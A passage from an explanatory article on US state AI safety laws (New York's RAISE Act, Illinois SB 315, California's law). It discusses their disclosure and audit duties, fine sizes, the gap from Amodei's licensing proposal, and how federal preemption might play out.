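| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
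| Illinois, SB 315 | start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the startups that concern Sacks. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every 16 minutes in early 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. The laws are more likely to work by making failures public, which could embarrass a company or help someone sue it.

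These laws give the public some of what it asked for in polls, but they fall well short of Amodei's plan. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure, while the Illinois audits are closer to the outside checks he wants. None of the three laws requires developers to get a license before releasing a model.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not repeal any of them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the midterms, although a federal standard may follow. If Trump vetoes that standard and lacks the votes in Congress to preempt state laws, AI companies will face the patchwork his administration has tried to prevent.
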